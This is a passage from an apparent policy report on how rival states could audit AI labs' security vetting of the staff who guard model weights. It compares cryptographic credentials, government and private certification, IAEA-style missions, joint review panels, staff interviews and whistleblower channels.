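Most of the components exist. *Data Minimisation in Communication Protocols* (2012) describes the credentials used in Identity Mixer, a system that lets people prove facts about themselves anonymously. *EL PASSO*, a 2020 design for signing in to websites, uses similar credentials and lets users prove statements about details they keep hidden. According to *Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, researchers at Google and Microsoft have found ways to turn ordinary signed credentials into anonymous ones, so an issuer of vetting credentials might be able to keep its existing signature system. Connecting these tools to a lab's doors and accounts, and letting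 a rival state check the connection, would probably be harder than the cryptography.

None of these methods can judge whether an adjudicator was right to accept someone's explanation for a large debt. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system could read sensitive material and release only a non-sensitive conclusion, which they rate as moderately feasible within one to four years. Such a system could read all sixty custodians' full files and report whether the adjudicators had followed the rules. Both states would have to trust the model not to favour one side or leak what it had read. They could use commitments to confirm that it had received the files the lab originally declared, but those files might describe interviews that never took place.

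## Auditing through a third party

A third party could read the vetting files, or issue the credentials behind a cryptographic proof, and give the auditing state only a conclusion. The auditing state would have to trust the third party to judge honestly, and the host state would have to trust it to keep secrets.

| Third party | What it could see | Who would trust it | What it could report |
|---|---|---|---|
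| Host-state agency | Everything, including intelligence | The host state and perhaps its allies | That the lab meets a government standard |
| Private audit firm | Rules, totals and a sample of records | Customers and investors, and a rival state if it helped choose the firm | What the firm tested and what failed |
| International or joint body | Whatever both states agree to show | Both states, up to a point | Pass or fail, or a confidential report |

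### The host state as certifier

Britain already certifies how companies manage cleared staff. Under its Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) scheme, a defence contractor can put its own employees forward for government clearances if it shows that it will look after cleared staff properly. Government officials still decide who gets a clearance. Officials had assured 277 companies by February 2025 (Government Security Centres, 2025).

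A unit of the Ministry of Defence assesses each company against written standards on governance, insider risk, screening, continuing care of cleared staff, monitoring, discipline and security culture. For example, a company must train line managers to recognise worrying behaviour, and its personnel department must tell its security staff about relevant problems. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Personnel Reliability Framework* says that the scheme does not measure a company's overall maturity in personnel security, which takes a much deeper assessment.

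The assessors routinely see very little about individuals. A company sends its policies and procedures, and once a year it reports totals, such as the number of clearances it sponsors, trips by cleared staff to high-threat countries, and security incidents. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* (2021) tells companies not to send live registers of clearance holders, or information about individuals beyond what the application form asks for. Companies submit a blank template of the register instead. Officials can also visit and inspect records.

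A foreign auditor who asked an AI lab for written rules and totals would be asking for roughly what Britain routinely asks of its own contractors. But British officials need no more than this because another part of their government has vetted each person and holds the file. The foreign auditor would have no such file.

A rival would have trouble judging what a British certificate was worth. Under HM Government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021), the Ministry of Defence has sole discretion over who qualifies, keeps its scoring criteria secret and allows no appeal. Companies may not advertise that they have passed. The ministry's *Facility Security Clearance Policy and Guidance* (2024) explains that Britain also treats a company site's clearance to hold secrets as sensitive, because publicity could increase the threat to the site. Britain would have to relax some of this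 secrecy to tell a Chinese official that a lab had passed, and the official still could not read the criteria.

A government certificate would still have some value. If a minister signed a false certificate under a treaty, the state would be in breach of that treaty, and a defector or a leak might expose the lie years later. This would discourage casual lies, but probably not a violation that the government considered worth the risk. The host state could make its certificates more credible by publishing the scoring criteria and letting foreign officials watch its assessors at work.

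The host state could also screen individuals and share only the result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of US security rules, suggests that labs could submit the names of people seeking sensitive posts to a federal agency, which would search security databases and answer pass or fail. The US government screened chemical plant staff against a terrorism watchlist in this way until the programme's legal authority expired in 2023, and identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. An AI lab could tell an auditor that all sixty of its weight custodians had passed. But such databases contain people the host state already suspects, so a pass would not rule out a recruit nobody had noticed or an officer of the host state's own intelligence service.

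### What private auditors check

Companies already pay private auditors to check staff screening, mostly to reassure customers. ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, calls for background checks before people join and on an ongoing basis afterward. The checks should be lawful and in proportion to the sensitivity of what people will handle. A company can leave this requirement out if it justifies doing so. The auditor reads the policy, talks to staff and looks at some personnel records, then issues a certificate that lasts three years, subject to yearly visits.

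SOC 2, a framework from the American accountants' professional body, requires less of the company, but its reports give more detail about what the auditor did. The company writes its own controls, such as completing a background check before each new employee's start date. In the more thorough version of the audit, an accountant tests whether each control worked over a period of months, usually by picking names from a list of new employees and asking for their background check records. The accountant's report describes every test and any failures.

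Anthropic and OpenAI have both obtained ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, but these audits reveal little about the people who guard model weights. Suppose a lab hires 1,500 people in a year, ten of them as weight custodians, and the auditor samples 25. The chance that the sample includes any of the ten is about 16%. The auditor would also look for proof that the check was completed, not ask whether the adjudicator should have worried about a candidate's debts. An agreement could require a separate sample of custodians, but finding auditors who can judge an adjudicator's reasoning would be harder, since most people with that experience have worked for a government.

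ISO 27001 does have the advantage, for an agreement between rivals, that it covers staff screening and that the United States and China already have a way of recognising each other's auditors. National accreditation bodies supervise the firms that issue certificates, and the American and Chinese bodies both belong to an arrangement whose members accept each other's accreditations. That arrangement was built for trade, though, where a worthless certificate usually does much less harm than the theft of a model.

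Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, covering industries from nuclear power to payment cards, and found that companies often fail to meet security requirements when nobody independent checks them. The Defense Department, for example, used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and the department now requires many contractors to hire outside assessors.

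Outside assessors also make mistakes. According to Mitch and colleagues, some of the scanning tools used to check payment-card security missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Experts also told them that rigid rules encourage companies to tick boxes. An auditor of vetting could quickly confirm that every custodian had been interviewed, and a lab that knew this might hold short, useless interviews. However, the researchers could not establish which regimes produced the best security, because companies publish so little about how well their defences work.

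### Proposals for auditing AI labs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits designed for AI companies that would cover risks including model theft. It defines four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much dishonesty the audit could withstand.

At the lowest level, an auditor would spend a few weeks at the lab and largely accept its statement that it had vetted sixty custodians. At the second level, the auditor would gather direct evidence for months and could discover that rescreenings were overdue, but would still assume that the lab was not actively lying. At the third level, several auditors would work with the lab for years and catch most concealment. Only the fourth level is meant to withstand a well-resourced attempt to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it could be used to verify cooperation between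 the United States and China. A fourth-level audit would involve several independent teams, inspections and staff interviews at short notice, and rewards for whistleblowers. The auditors might need security clearances and might have to come from more than one country.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that audits at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and those at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They considered the fourth level infeasible in January 2026 and thought it might be possible by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. That forecast depends largely on technology for monitoring chips and models, so states could probably start auditing staff vetting earlier.

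Under the proposal, someone other than the lab would also pay for the more demanding audits, since a firm that depends on a lab's fees has a reason to go easy on it. US importers showed little interest when they had to pay private firms to inspect their Chinese suppliers, so governments might have to pay for vetting audits anyway. The auditor would assume the worst if a lab refused access without good reason. That rule would be hard to apply to vetting, because privacy law and the protection of intelligence sources are good reasons to withhold a file, and a lab with something to hide could cite them too.

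### The IAEA's nuclear security missions

Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has sent teams of foreign experts to review nuclear security, including staff trustworthiness, but only when a government invites them. IAEA guidance says each state should decide which nuclear workers need a trustworthiness check and how to carry it out, within its own privacy laws. The experts compare the state's rules with this guidance, visit facilities and talk to the people who run them. The United States hosted a mission in 2013 and China hosted one in 2017.

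These missions show that both countries will let outsiders review security at some sensitive sites, but the host chooses what the experts see. The American mission, for example, visited a civilian research reactor in Maryland, not a weapons laboratory. The host also receives the full report and decides who else may read it. A few governments have published edited versions.

If an AI agreement copied these missions, a lab could get frank advice on its vetting, but the auditing state would learn little more than that a mission had taken place. The experts could instead send both governments a short conclusion. Labs would then have less reason to be frank, since admitting a weakness might get them accused of breaking the agreement.

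### A joint panel that reports only pass or fail

The United States and China could each appoint three people to read the files of an American lab's sixty custodians in a guarded room in San Francisco. The panel would take nothing out of the room and report only whether the lab had passed. Baker and colleagues recommend yes-or-no results for checks on AI models, because longer answers can leak more information. If a finding is ambiguous, they suggest that the verifying side first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those used in arms control, and then investigate more closely.

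A single verdict on all sixty files would reveal almost nothing about any one custodian, but the panel members would still remember what they had read. The Chinese members would go home knowing, for example, which engineer had gambling debts. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in company takeovers, where a "clean team" reads confidential information and stays out of decisions that could exploit it. Lawyers on such a team risk their careers if they talk, but a government could order its own panel members to talk, and the host state would probably never find out. Giving a joint panel access to the full files is therefore close to disclosing them to the rival government.

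The panel could divide the work to reduce this risk. The Chinese members would write the questions and choose files by number, and readers from other countries, acceptable to both governments, would open the files. Beijing would then have to rely on those readers' account of what the files contain. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, allow each other more direct access. Since the early 1990s, inspectors from each country have checked the other's nuclear plants for a joint agency. But those inspectors count nuclear material, whereas vetting files describe people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

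The panel would also need a voting rule. If a pass required a unanimous vote, either government could fail the other's labs to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. If a majority were enough, the three Americans and three Chinese might split evenly every time. A neutral chair could break the tie, but that would make the chair the most attractive target for bribery.

### Who vets the auditors

An auditor who had read the files at five labs would know more about their weak points than any single custodian, so intelligence services would want to recruit such auditors. The auditors would need vetting, and each state would want proof that the vetting was done well. If more auditors were sent to check, states would want the same proof about them.

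Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of accountancy firms. The accountancy firm KPMG hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Some KPMG staff then revised their paperwork on those audits, and in 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle the case. A lab that learned in advance which vetting files an auditor would open could similarly revise them before the audit.

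Adding auditors makes the verdict more trustworthy but the files less safe. If several auditors work independently, one who is honest and competent may be enough to expose a false pass, but each added auditor is another person who could leak a file. If each auditor had a 2% chance of secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, the chance that at least one of six did would be about 11%.

In arms control, states have dealt with this by naming their inspectors in advance and letting the other side refuse individuals. Under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each country gave the other a list of inspectors and could object to people on the other's list. The IAEA tells a government the name, nationality and qualifications of each proposed inspector, and the government can refuse any of them. This lets the host state run its own checks on the inspectors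 without seeing how anyone else vetted them.

A host can abuse the right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, whom the IAEA's head described as about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The right doesn't reliably keep spies out either. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence agents had worked under cover in United Nations teams inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes. An AI agreement could limit refusals, for instance by letting the host reject no more than six of twelve people nominated by the auditing state. The host could also require the auditors to work in pairs and show each pair only part of a file.

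These lists name the inspectors, not the people who guard the weapons. They are a good precedent for two states exchanging the names of vetting auditors, but not for a lab handing over the names of its custodians.

### Interviews with staff

Custodians know a lot about how the lab vetted them, so an auditor could learn much by interviewing them, without reading their vetting files. The auditor might ask whether anyone interviewed them before they got access, whether the questions went beyond the vetting form, and when the lab last rescreened them. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim about AI.

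Suppose the lab skipped the vetting interview for twelve of its sixty custodians, and the auditor talks to ten custodians chosen at random. If everyone answers honestly, the auditor has a 91% chance of meeting at least one of the twelve. If each of the twelve has a one-half probability of lying, the chance of hearing the truth from at least one falls to about 66%. Interviews are a good way to find widespread carelessness, but they are much weaker against a single planted agent, who would describe a perfect vetting process.

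Having a host-state official in the room would make it harder to recruit a custodian, but it would also discourage candour, as it did on the joint factory visits in China. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to narrow questions that both sides have agreed on. The two sides could also have someone from a neutral country ask the questions, and interview other employees along with the custodians so that the interviewer would not know who had access to the weights.

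### Whistleblower channels

A whistleblower can report things that no file contains. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's claims in confidence. If a lab told the auditing state that sixty people could access the model weights, an engineer who read the claim might know of another person with access. Sampling the files or checking a cryptographic proof could miss that person.

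The method works best when many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though automation may shrink such teams. Far fewer people would know that a lab had cleared an intelligence officer as a favour to the government, perhaps only the adjudicator and an executive. Both would probably be loyal and might see nothing wrong with it.

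Speaking to a foreign auditor could be dangerous for staff. US law punishes passing trade secrets to a foreign government with up to fifteen years in prison, and China's secrecy and espionage laws are at least as threatening. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI employees who report serious risks to state or federal authorities, but it doesn't cover reports to another country. The vetting rules in the SL5 draft also require people at level 3 and above to report foreign contacts, so an engineer who spoke to a foreign inspector in secret would break her access agreement. If she also held a government clearance and lost it, American courts would probably not review the decision. An audit agreement would have to make reports to the auditor lawful and exempt them from the vetting rules.

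A legal right to speak privately may still not be enough. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad. According to Hans Blix, who led the UN teams, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews by 7 March 2003, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms.

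Baker and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face meetings between employees and the verifying side, which would make it harder for a government to silence people. If all sixty custodians attended a meeting every few months, nobody would stand out by going. But if the auditors then failed the lab over something only three people knew, the lab would suspect those three. Reporting the failure without giving reasons would protect the person who spoke, but the lab wouldn't know what to fix.
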